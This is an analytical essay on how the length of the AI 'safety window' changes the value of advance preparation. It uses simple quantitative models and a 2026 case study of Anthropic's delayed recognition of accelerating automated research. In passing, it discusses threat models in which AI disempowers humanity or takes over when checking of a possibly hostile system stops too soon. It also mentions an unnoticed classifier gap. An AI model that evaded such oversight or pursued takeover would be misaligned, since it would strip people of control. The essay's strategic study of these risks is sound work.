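# How the value of advance preparation changes with the length of the AI safety window

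## The safety window and the choice between preparing and adapting

The AI safety window is the period when AI systems can already contribute greatly to making AI safe and people can still control them. Before it opens, humans do most of the research on AI safety. After it closes, AI is so powerful that nobody can correct a serious mistake in how it was built. The window's length is unknown, but while it lasts, a great deal of capable AI labor is available and using it well can still help.

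Anyone who expects such a window has to decide how much to do beforehand and how much to leave until it opens. They can write software, draw up plans, negotiate agreements and stockpile supplies now, while they know little about what future systems will look like. Or they can save money and attention for the window, when they will know more and have better help, but perhaps very little time.

### Two edges and a length

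The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls this period a "sweet spot". By his definition, the window opens when AI systems become capable enough to radically improve our ability to develop AI safely, judge how risky a given step is, and hold back when a step is too risky. It closes when they have a workable way of disempowering humanity despite the precautions people have taken.

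Both edges of the window depend on more than the AI itself. A model capable of good safety research adds little if people can't get it to do that research or can't tell the results from bad research. Better monitoring or computer security can delay the closing edge, because it may stop a system that could otherwise overpower humanity. The edges are also imprecise. AI might become useful for negotiating agreements before it becomes useful for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), in which case the window would open earlier for negotiation than for research.

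Carlsmith defines the window's edges as levels of capability, but anyone making a plan has to think in months. The length of the window is the distance in capability between the two edges divided by the speed at which AI crosses it, so doubling the speed halves the window. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that the distance is small and progress so fast that the world passes through the window very quickly. A worse possibility is that no sweet spot exists, because any AI able to help that much could already take over.

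The length of the window is separate from the date on which it opens, though the two are easily confused. A window that opened in 2036 and closed three months later would leave most of a decade to prepare but hardly any time to adapt. One that opened in 2027 and closed in 2031 would leave little time to prepare but several years to adapt. Someone who says "we don't have much time" could mean either, and a sensible way to divide effort between preparing and adapting in one case would be a poor choice in the other.

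In *How to think about slowing AI*, written for a 2023 debate on pausing AI development, AI strategy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman treats the time until developers deploy critical systems and the length of "crunch time", the period just before that deployment, as separate variables. Critical systems are AI systems that could cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned. One variable can grow while the other shrinks. If a moratorium holds developers back for two years and they then rush to make up part of the lost ground, they deploy critical systems later than they would have, but crunch time is shorter.

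The safety window may already have opened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From "final crunch time" to a plan

The phrase "final crunch time" dates from 2021 and refers to a scenario in which most alignment work happens in the last few years or months, on systems close to the dangerous ones. People in AI alignment sometimes argue that nobody can tell years ahead which alignment work will matter, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. If they are right and most of the work does happen late, the job in the meantime is largely to equip whoever is working at the end as well as possible.

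Researchers preparing for the window would need a place at the frontier of AI development, where a developer would actually build their findings into its systems. They should already know whatever they would otherwise have to study during the window. That obviously includes machine learning and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and it might include computer security and geopolitics. They would also want research habits that let them notice early when a line of work is unproductive. The 2021 proposal also included practice periods, a week or perhaps a month each year in which researchers maximize output regardless of cost, to learn which expensive arrangements really help. New AI tools might arrive monthly or faster, so some people could work full time on turning each one into a working routine and teaching it to everyone else.

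That list is mostly training and positioning, with almost no alignment research. A research result obtained years early depends on a guess about what future AI will be like, but a habit of picking up new tools quickly depends much less on that guess.

In another post, *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman gives several reasons why time near the end, or "crunch time", may be worth more. Stronger models speed up technical research. People can see more clearly what the critical systems will look like, so they can choose better projects. Governments and companies are more alert to the danger. Developers can pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a particular system safe, because that system now exists. On the other hand, more people are competing for influence and the world may be changing much faster. He cautiously concludes that crunch time is broadly more valuable than the time before it,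 but how much more is unclear and depends on the goal. Many of the advantages also depend on whether anyone realizes that the end is near, so a window that nobody recognizes could easily be wasted.

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that some safety work can only happen late, since nobody can check the source code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it is written. He disputes that this justifies moving resources from present research to the future. Later researchers will know more, but they will be in a rush, with less careful competitors close behind, and most work does not go ten times faster with ten times as many people. Conceptual research may need years, and persuading a field to accept the results may need years more. Complicated tools also take time to build and debug. These lead times do not shrink if the safety window turns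 out to be short, so anyone who hopes to improvise may not have time to finish a project that takes three years.

### Cotra's twelve months

Ajeya Cotra estimated how much AI could speed up progress in an October 2025 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. She had led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. She said crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all AI research and development at the leading company, or perhaps at several. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months.

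Cotra's default is about twelve months from that point to an uncontrollable superintelligence that could easily take over. Other guesses vary widely, and Nick Bostrom's categories of takeoff, as *Superintelligence 6* summarizes them, range from minutes to centuries. Cotra does not think twelve months is enough, and given a clear warning, she would want the world to extend that period to ten years or more. But she thinks the same basic plan applies whether the world gets one year or ten.

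By default, nearly all AI labor would go into making still better AI. Cotra would redirect as much of it as possible to protection against the next generation of systems, so that each generation helps people control the one after it. Some of this labor would go to alignment research, and some to finding and patching software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. AI could also help detect new pathogens and develop treatments, and perhaps help people negotiate compromises and reason better together.

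Cotra told 80,000 Hours that for this to work, there has to be a window when AI transforms safety research but is not yet uncontrollable. People have to notice the window as they approach it, and it has to last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. The AI also has to be good at more than AI research. People must then decide how far to trust it. If they check everything it does, the checking becomes a bottleneck, but if they stop checking too soon, they give a possibly hostile system the chance to take over.

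The requirement that AI be broadly useful can fail even when there is plenty of time. Cotra describes AIs that are exceptionally good at improving AI but no good at anything else, not even safety research that closely resembles it. People could then spend six months or a year knowing exactly what was happening but having no useful help from AI. If the safety window is defined as a time when AI can contribute greatly to safety, it would not have opened.

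Cotra's crunch time and the safety window need not start together. If AI becomes really useful for safety four months after it has automated AI research, the safety window is eight months long, not her twelve. If it becomes useful earlier, the window is longer than crunch time. There is some reason to expect this for at least part of the work, because much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and Cotra said that safety researchers she knew were already getting large speed-ups.

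Cotra acknowledges that the plan to redirect AI labor does not work if the window lasts only days or weeks, because people would probably not even notice what was happening before it was too late. Somebody has to notice and convince the people in charge, who then have to reassign computing power. The AIs have to do the work, and somebody has to check the results and put them to use. Each step can take a few weeks if the window lasts a year, but the steps do not all fit into two weeks, however fast the AIs do their part. About all that could still help is whatever is already in place and needs no new decision, such as security measures already running on the computers that matter.

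### What people can prepare

"Preparation" covers very different things, and it helps to have a concrete case of each.

Some preparation consists of building things in advance. Cotra's prime candidate is a stockpile of protective equipment and vaccines, because physical infrastructure takes a long time to build and early AIs may not help much. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* discusses a software example, test beds for comparing safety methods.

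Research results are another kind, such as a safety technique that works on today's models, with a principled reason to expect it to work on much stronger ones. The same post argues that such techniques look relatively more attractive if present work will feed into later automated research.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes Bumpers, a plan for early AGI systems. It starts from the premise that developers may have to use such systems before anyone understands them deeply, and relies on the hypothesis that people can detect misalignment in them well enough to act.

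A commitment binds someone in advance. For example, a company might pledge a fixed share of its computing power to safety from the day AI automates its research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra pointed out that the leading companies all expect to use AI for safety but don't specify how much. She thinks their plans are most likely to fail because they assign too little AI labor to safety. A company with AIs equivalent to 100,000 very able researchers might assign only 100 of them to it.

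Reserve capacity means money, equipment or people held ready. A funder could own the chips that run AI models, rent them out in ordinary times and take them back in crunch time. It could also hold shares in chipmakers, so that its funds rise with the price of computing. An organization with practiced staff is also reserve capacity. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from the research group Forethought, proposes an independent body to test the character of AI models, including whether they refuse requests appropriately.

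Reserve capacity doesn't fit neatly into either preparing or adapting, because people build it in advance so that they can decide later how to use it.

Work inside the window is just as varied. The central example is automated alignment research, in which AIs propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about the parts that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. Another example is bargaining. AI might draft an excellent agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet and agree to it. Work inside the window also includes adapting to new information. A funder that finds AI unexpectedly good at mathematics could move its grants toward mathematical approaches to safety, which few people would have thought wise a year earlier.

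### The common claim

How should effort be split between the two? A common answer is that short windows reward preparation and long windows reward flexibility.

The case for preparing in advance is simple when the safety window is short. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI research speeds itself up, the world will have to handle major challenges much faster than its institutions were designed to. It says people should prepare for many of these challenges beforehand because there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. When the window is long, the case for flexibility is that people will have several years, better information and much better tools, so they can redo most of what was prepared and do it better. Any money spent early on a wrong guess will no longer be available to them.

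Preparation plausibly matters more when the window is short, but this depends on the kind of preparation. For example, a finished piece of safety research might save researchers two months of work whether the window lasts three months or three years, and those two months are a much larger share of the short window. But a test bed that lets researchers get a fifth more done each month is more useful in a long window, because it adds about eighteen days' worth of research over three months and more than seven months' worth over three years.

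## Three kinds of preparation and how window length affects each

The claim that short windows reward preparation rests on an argument with four premises, though people who make the claim seldom spell them out:

1. Work done in advance replaces work that somebody would otherwise have to do in the window.
2. That work is still usable when the window opens.
3. Extra work has diminishing returns, so another month adds less to a problem that has already had a lot of attention.
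4. A longer window allows more work inside it.

If all four are true, a month of preparation is worth less in a longer window, because it is a smaller share of all the work people do.

### Where the argument can fail

The premise that preparation and research in the window can replace each other fails for tools such as test beds, which speed up that research instead. It can also fail when nothing done in the window could make up for a lack of earlier preparation. If a vaccine factory takes two years to build, a one-year window is no better than a one-month window for someone who hasn't started.

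Prepared work that becomes obsolete before the window opens is worth nothing, however long the window lasts. How quickly work becomes obsolete depends mostly on how AI changes before the window, and much less on the window's length.

The argument that a stored month of research is worth more in a short window holds only if returns diminish. If every month of research added the same amount to the chance of a good outcome, a stored month would be worth as much in a long window as in a short one. If returns increased for a while, because early results are useless until enough of them fit together, a stored month could even be worth more in the longer window.

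We have decent reason to expect diminishing returns from work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about difficulty usually covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a problem might need anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range within that span. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step takes 90 researcher-years and the second takes 900. The chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of an extra unit of effort is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total.

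Cotton-Barratt used this to compare safety work for AI arriving within two decades with work for AI arriving in the five decades after that. He collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the median guesses, early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival, but the late problem would receive ten times the resources. After a modest adjustment for people's better understanding of the near future, extra resources for the early case came out about three times as valuable. The guesses varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 times for resources), so the factor of three deserves little trust. He compared arrival dates, not window lengths, but the reasoning still applies because it only requires that one scenario gets much less work than the other.

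The last premise, that longer windows allow more work, fails whenever something other than time is in short supply. The AIs might be very good at improving AI but useless for safety, which was one of Cotra's worries. Or the few people able to check the results might already be fully occupied. Extra months then add little, so work done in advance keeps its value. The premise also fails for very short windows. If serious work takes more than two months to start, a two-month window is no more useful than a one-month window.

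### A simple model

These effects pull in different directions, so it helps to put numbers on them. The numbers below are an illustration and nobody should read them as forecasts. Let the total amount of useful work be

W = dP + s × max(0, T − L)

where W is in months of research at the pace people manage without AI help. P is the number of months of preparation, and d is the usable share, the fraction of prepared work that still applies when the window opens. T is the window length in months. L is the response lag, the time people lose to noticing the window, deciding what to do and getting organized. The research speed-up, s, is how many months of unaided research people get done in one calendar month with AI help. The "max" is there because a window shorter than the lag leaves no time for in-window work, and the amount of work can't be negative.

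Based on Cotton-Barratt's argument, the value of all this work is ln W, the natural logarithm of the total amount of useful work. A small gain in value is therefore roughly equal to the fractional increase in useful work, so a gain of 0.05 means about 5% more.

This example uses two years of preparation (P = 24), half of which is still usable (d = 0.5), a three-month lag (L = 3) and a threefold speed-up (s = 3). A threefold speed-up is plausible for the start of a window. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible AI company with a small lead, in which the preparation phase ends when AI has accelerated AI research labor roughly threefold. Safety research might speed up by more or less than that, and the factor would presumably grow as AI improved, but the model keeps s fixed.

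This section uses window lengths of 2, 3, 6, 12 and 36 months, which cover much of the range that people in the field plan for. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by how much political will exists and how much lead time it provides for safety work. He assumed ten years of lead time with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if only a leading company is willing to use up its lead. Lead time isn't quite the same as window length, since a developer can waste its lead while the window is still open, but the two are close enough for choosing examples.

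The table shows the value of three improvements at each window length. The first is a 25th month of stored work, meaning work done in advance that people would otherwise have to do during the window. The second is lag-cutting preparation that lets serious work start one month sooner. The third is productivity-raising preparation that makes every month of work in the window yield 10% more.

| Window length (months) | Useful work, W | Gain from one more month of stored work | Gain from cutting the lag by one month | Gain from 10% more in-window speed |
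|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.041 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.041 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.024 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 39 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 111 | 0.0045 | 0.03 | 0.085 |

Stored work loses value as the window lengthens, as the common claim predicts. An extra month of it always adds half a month of usable work, but that half month is added to a total of 12 months in a two-month window and 111 months in a three-year window, so its value falls by a factor of nine. The fall is steeper if AI speeds research up more. With a tenfold speed-up instead of a threefold one, a stored month would be worth about 0.005 in a twelve-month window, roughly the same as in a three-year window with the threefold speed-up.

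Cutting the lag from three months to two gains nothing in a two-month window, because people would start only as the window closes. In a three-month window, the same cut gives them a month of AI-assisted research where they had none, and this is the largest number in the table. In longer windows the value declines, because one more month matters less to people who already have nine or thirty-three.

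A partial reduction in the lag can therefore achieve nothing. With a two-month window, a government that shortens its decision process from three months to two gains nothing, but shortening it from two months to one gains 0.22. Someone reviewing only the first reduction might well conclude that faster decisions don't help, even though cutting another month would help a great deal.

The model depends only on T − L, so adding a month to the window is worth as much as cutting a month from the lag. This matters because people may be able to lengthen the window on purpose. Bostrom (2026) modeled when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive now, and found that for many parameter settings the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A well-timed pause has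 the same effect as quick mobilization, and in a very short window people might need both to get anything done.

Extra speed has no value if the window closes before in-window work begins, but beyond that point its value rises with the length of the window. A 10% increase in speed applies only to the work people do in the window, which is 43% of all useful work for a six-month window, 69% for a twelve-month window and 89% for a three-year window. As the window lengthens further, the gain approaches ln 1.1, or about 0.095.

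Cotton-Barratt found the same effect in a second model, where he assumed that a field grows exponentially, so that a 1% boost today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the advantage of working on the early scenario disappears. Under his colleagues' median guesses, work on the late scenario was then about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. Diminishing returns therefore favor the scenario with less time when preparation adds a fixed amount of work, but not when it multiplies the work that people do later.

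### Choosing between them

The table is a poor guide to what anyone should do, because the sizes of the improvements it compares are arbitrary. Cutting the lag by a month might take a few memos and a signature, or years of lobbying. But for any given window length, we can use the model to calculate how many months of stored work would be as good as each of the other improvements. The answer doesn't depend on the logarithm, since all three improvements work by raising W.

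In any window of three months or longer, cutting the lag by a month adds three months of useful work, while a month of stored work adds half a month. A month off the lag is therefore worth six months of stored work. Both become less valuable as the window lengthens, but the ratio between them stays the same. Someone who is sure that the window will outlast the lag can therefore choose between them without knowing more about its length, by estimating whether cutting the lag by a month would take more or less than six months of research.

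The value of a 10% gain in speed grows with the length of the window. It is worth about two months of stored work in a six-month window, a little over five in a twelve-month window and nearly twenty in a three-year window. Suppose a good test bed would provide this gain, and building it would take six researchers the same effort as five months of ordinary safety research. They should do the research if they expect a six-month window and build the test bed if they expect a three-year one. At twelve months, the two options would be worth nearly the same.

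In a two-month window, stored work is the only one of the three kinds of preparation with any value, however little effort the others take. This is the model's strongest support for the common claim, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the lag is three months. With no lag, a two-month window would contain six months' worth of AI-assisted research, a 10% gain in speed would be worth more than a month of stored work, and the results would be much like those for the other windows.

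The three kinds of preparation also affect each other's value. Better tools and an earlier start each make the other more valuable. The more work a group has already stored, the less either one adds. For example, a group with ten years of useful results stored would lose little by starting slowly with poor tools.

### When success has a threshold

The logarithm can overstate the value of extra preparation when the total amount of work is very small. Suppose that only a twentieth of prepared work survives until the window opens, so 24 months of preparation leave 1.2 usable months. In a two-month window, one more month of preparation gains 0.041, the same as when half of it survives, because in both cases the total grows by about 4%. But if making AI safe takes forty months of work, 1.25 usable months are hardly better than 1.2.

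Eliezer Yudkowsky made this kind of objection in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One character wants to help a startup that builds trading drones, though its chief doesn't take security seriously. She argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The other character, a security expert, answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. For a project that starts at 15%, though, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to get to 30% or 80%.

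The curve she has in mind is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top, where success is almost certain anyway. The model can use such a curve in place of the logarithm:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(W − W₀)))

Here W₀ is the amount of useful work that gives a 50% chance of success. Every five more months of useful work multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. The next table shows how much one more month of stored work raises the chance of success if the problem is hard (W₀ = 40) and if it is easy (W₀ = 12). Everything else is as before.

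| Window length (months) | Gain if the problem is hard (percentage points) | Gain if the problem is easy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 36 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the problem is easy, stored work is worth most in the shortest windows, as is commonly claimed. If the problem is hard, the order reverses, and a month of stored work is worth about sixty times as much in a twelve-month window as in a two-month one.

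The contrast is greater for the full two years of preparation. On the hard problem, that preparation raises the chance of success from 0.03% to 0.4% with a two-month window, and from 7% to 45% with a twelve-month window. The research is the same in both cases, but the longer window allows enough other work for it to make the difference between failure and success.

Stored work can still help in a very short window if there is enough of it. Doubling the preparation to 48 months would raise the chance of success to about 4%, and 80 months would raise it to 50%. Returns increase over this range, so the last year of preparation would add far more than the first. For a two-month window and a hard problem, preparation is therefore worthwhile only on a very large scale.

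The S-shaped curve also changes the results for the other two kinds of preparation. With the hard problem, cutting the lag by a month adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success in a three-month window, the length at which the logarithmic curve made it most valuable. In a twelve-month window, it adds 15 points. Extra speed from tools adds 13 points at twelve months but almost nothing at thirty-six, because success is by then almost certain without it. The value of tools therefore keeps rising with window length only while success without them is still uncertain.

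The logarithmic and S-shaped curves can be partly reconciled. Any single problem may well have a threshold, but people don't know where it is. If they spread their guesses about the threshold evenly over several orders of magnitude and average the resulting S-shaped curves, they get something close to Cotton-Barratt's logarithm. The logarithm therefore suits someone who has no idea how hard AI safety is. Someone who is confident that it is very hard should use a curve with a distant threshold, and should put less into stored work for the shortest windows than the first table suggests.

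*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes an S-shaped curve in its model of how fast funders should spend, with a similar effect. Funders who could reach the steep part did best by spending fast until they got there, while those stuck on the flat bottom part did better to spend at a steadier rate. The model also lets the user choose how well research and influence over AI developers can substitute for each other. If they are very poor substitutes, a large stock of one can't make up for having little of the other. The simple model here has no such limit because it adds stored and in-window work together. If stored research were useless without a few months of adaptation to the actual systems, it would lose most of its value in the two-month window, whatever the shape of the curve.

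A fair reply to the threshold objection is that safety involves many problems with different thresholds. Fixing a known hole in a company's computer security may take a few weeks, while understanding the goals of a superhuman AI may take decades. With good preparation, a short window might be enough to meet the low thresholds but none of the high ones, which could still be worth a lot if it gives researchers more time. But this reply supports preparation only for the easier problems, and gives no reason to expect much from two years of progress on a problem that needs twenty.

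### Why some things cost more in a hurry

So far the model has assumed that, apart from the help AI gives, work is equally easy to do at any time. Many things that people might want in the window don't fit that assumption. Researchers in business strategy call the problem "time compression diseconomies". *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) uses the idea to explain why firms can't quickly copy what their rivals have built up. In its example, an American visitor asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The visitor is confident that he can manage the good soil, the finest seed and fertilizer, and the daily watering that the lord describes, but the lord says this has to be kept up for five centuries.

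Dierickx and Cool describe the mechanism as the law of diminishing returns with time as the fixed input. Students in a one-year MBA program may learn less than students in a two-year program, even if the school doubles every input except time. Likewise, a firm that spends a given amount on research each year builds up more know-how than a firm that spends twice as much per year for half as long, even though both spend the same total.

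Dierickx and Cool compare a stock of know-how or trust to the water in a bathtub. Anyone can open the tap further in an instant, but the level takes time to rise, and some of the water leaks out meanwhile. An AI company can double its safety budget in an afternoon, but its safety know-how takes longer to build. It also can't buy trust, which they say comes from a history of honest dealing.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling the rate of spending on safety research makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. (Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the model's inputs, and sometimes only five.) If the guess is right, spending the same money in half the time produces about 62% as much research. To produce the same amount of research in half the time, a funder would have to spend ten times as fast, and the total cost would be five times as high.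 Doing two years of research in three months would cost 128 times as much. The guess can't support an extrapolation that large, but even a much smaller increase in cost would make many crash programs unaffordable.

The effect can have several causes. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* shows with a formal model that diminishing returns to effort are enough by themselves. Almeida Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, also examined cycle time and limits on absorption. An experiment that needs six weeks to run can't finish sooner, however many people are waiting for the result, and an organization with ten experienced staff can't train two hundred newcomers at once. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, counted "serial depth" among the reasons some work is more valuable when done early.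 When each step needs the result of the one before, extra researchers can't do the steps in parallel.

The evidence from industry is mixed, and it suggests that working faster doesn't always cost more. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated the cost of speeding up 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. Only 12% of the projects would have become more expensive. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million per project by finishing a month sooner, because most firms were working more slowly than was efficient. AI safety organizations probably have some slack of this kind too. But taking a month off a large construction project is a mild speedup, and the study doesn't show what happens when people try to fit years of work into weeks.

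Gaining experience may be harder to speed up than construction. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that the fastest-growing fertility clinics in the United Kingdom improved their success rates more slowly as they gained experience. The penalty was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases and smaller where someone was responsible for coordinating the different specialists. Fast-growing clinics may differ in other ways, so growth may not explain the whole gap. Still, a safety team that expands tenfold in the first month of a window would be taking on complex cases with little time to coordinate, close to the conditions under which the clinics' penalty was largest.

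Secure software seems to be another stock of this kind. The expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue expects that securing a new kind of system will take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and she calls even that very optimistic. She rejects the idea that a team could add security in a couple of weeks at the end. AI may shorten the work a good deal, since it is best at writing and checking code. It would do less to help a team whose members have never worked together, or two governments that have never inspected each other's computers.

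For stocks that take a long time to build however much people spend, the value of starting early drops sharply once the window is long enough to build them from scratch. Suppose an experienced inspection team normally takes eighteen months to build, and at least twelve even with unlimited money. With a three-month lag, people who begin only when the window opens will have their team after fifteen months at the earliest. If the window is shorter than that, they can have a team only by preparing in advance. In a three-year window, preparation still saves fifteen months of waiting, but people can build a team without it.

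A team like that still needs time to act. In a two-month window, it might still be waiting for authorization when the window closes, in which case it would have made no difference. Having the team ready helps most in windows of perhaps six to fifteen months, because that is enough time for an existing team to do useful work but not enough to build one first.

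## Time lost to noticing, deciding and mobilizing

A team that is ready to work but waiting for authorization loses time to the response lag. The simple model treats this lag as a single three-month delay, but it has three parts with different causes: recognition (noticing that the window has opened), decision, and mobilization (moving people, money and computing power to the new work).

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar split in 1948 for policies meant to steady an economy. He distinguished the time a government takes to recognize that it needs to act, the time it then takes to act, and the time the action takes to have an effect. A government that takes a year to notice a recession and agree on a tax cut may cut taxes during the recovery. Friedman therefore preferred arrangements that need no new decision. When incomes fall, for example, people owe less income tax without anyone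 having to identify a recession first.

### What the delay costs

A three-month lag takes up half of a six-month window but only a twelfth of a three-year one. The table shows how much working time people gain if they cut the lag from three months to one.

| Window length | Share lost to a three-month lag | Working time with a three-month lag | Working time with a one-month lag | Gain in working time |
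|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 3 months | 5 months | 67% |
| 1 year | 25% | 9 months | 11 months | 22% |
| 3 years | 8% | 33 months | 35 months | 6% |

If each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up, and a week saved on deciding is worth as much as a week saved on noticing. But some steps can overlap. Suppose recognition takes a month, the decision six weeks and mobilization two weeks. An organization that mobilizes while its leaders are still deciding saves two weeks. Mobilizing even faster would save no more time, because the decision takes longer. The organization also risks mobilizing for nothing, since its leaders may say no.

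The lag also depends on the kind of work. A safety researcher who uses AI every day can switch to a better model the day it is released, without waiting for anyone to announce that a window has opened. The long delays affect steps that require convincing many people, such as giving half of a company's computing power to safety or asking a government to step in.

### How long recognition took at Anthropic

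The AI company Anthropic is an unusually well-documented case of slow recognition. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with AI automation of the research plausibly a major reason.

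Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition, because Anthropic means two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined increase is ninefold, and two years' worth would be 81-fold. Anthropic also has to compare the new pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend also has to look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

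In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. On October 26, it warned investors in its stock market filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it amended the filing to admit that it had already been late to identify one. Zinner (2026) found this change by comparing successive versions of the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the same amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which Rijo (2026) quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

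On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The nonprofit evaluator METR had meanwhile examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report, with access to the private version. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, so "less than 2" was true but not very informative. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and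 Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. After reading the published findings, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

The faster progress began in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, so an outside body took about thirteen months to establish publicly what was happening. A twelve-month window that opened when the acceleration began would already have closed. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence in less than a year, which would leave the world less time to respond than it took to notice the change.

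Thirteen months probably overestimates the recognition lag, though. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR judged causes other than AI to have played a large role in late 2025, so there was less to recognize at first. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in mid-July, its determination came just under four months later. If current models still fall short of the threshold, as Anthropic believes, the determination came early. The threshold also measures how much AI speeds up AI development, and AI could become useful for safety work before or after that threshold is crossed.

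### Why noticing is slow

Part of the delay arises because it takes time to distinguish a faster trend from measurement error. Suppose a capability score normally rises by one point a month, and the pace doubles. Each month, the score moves one more point above what people would have expected. If the score for any one model can easily be off by four points, a single result won't clearly stand out for more than four months. Several results together would show the change sooner, but only if developers finish new models often enough. In a six-month window, most of the time would be gone before anyone could be confident that the pace had changed.

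Tests also become less reliable just as their results become more important, because they have too few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. The Decoder reported that when METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR considered its measurements in that range unstable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

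Anthropic ran into the same difficulty earlier in the year. Its models had already scored too high on most autonomy tests for the results to be useful, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the survey weak evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it. People who are waiting for full automation can miss such an acceleration.

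Experts outside the companies also failed to anticipate the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the plans for different amounts of lead time, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR's findings appeared, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 for a newly released model. A later estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who relied on public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

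A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. In a window shorter than eleven months, people could rely on a prepared safeguard throughout without learning that part of it was missing.

### Deciding and mobilizing

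People may recognize a change without acting on it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where about seven of ten participants expected that AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them, they retreated to a much weaker idea of what such AI would be. A board could likewise accept that its company had crossed a threshold and still see no reason to do anything unusual.

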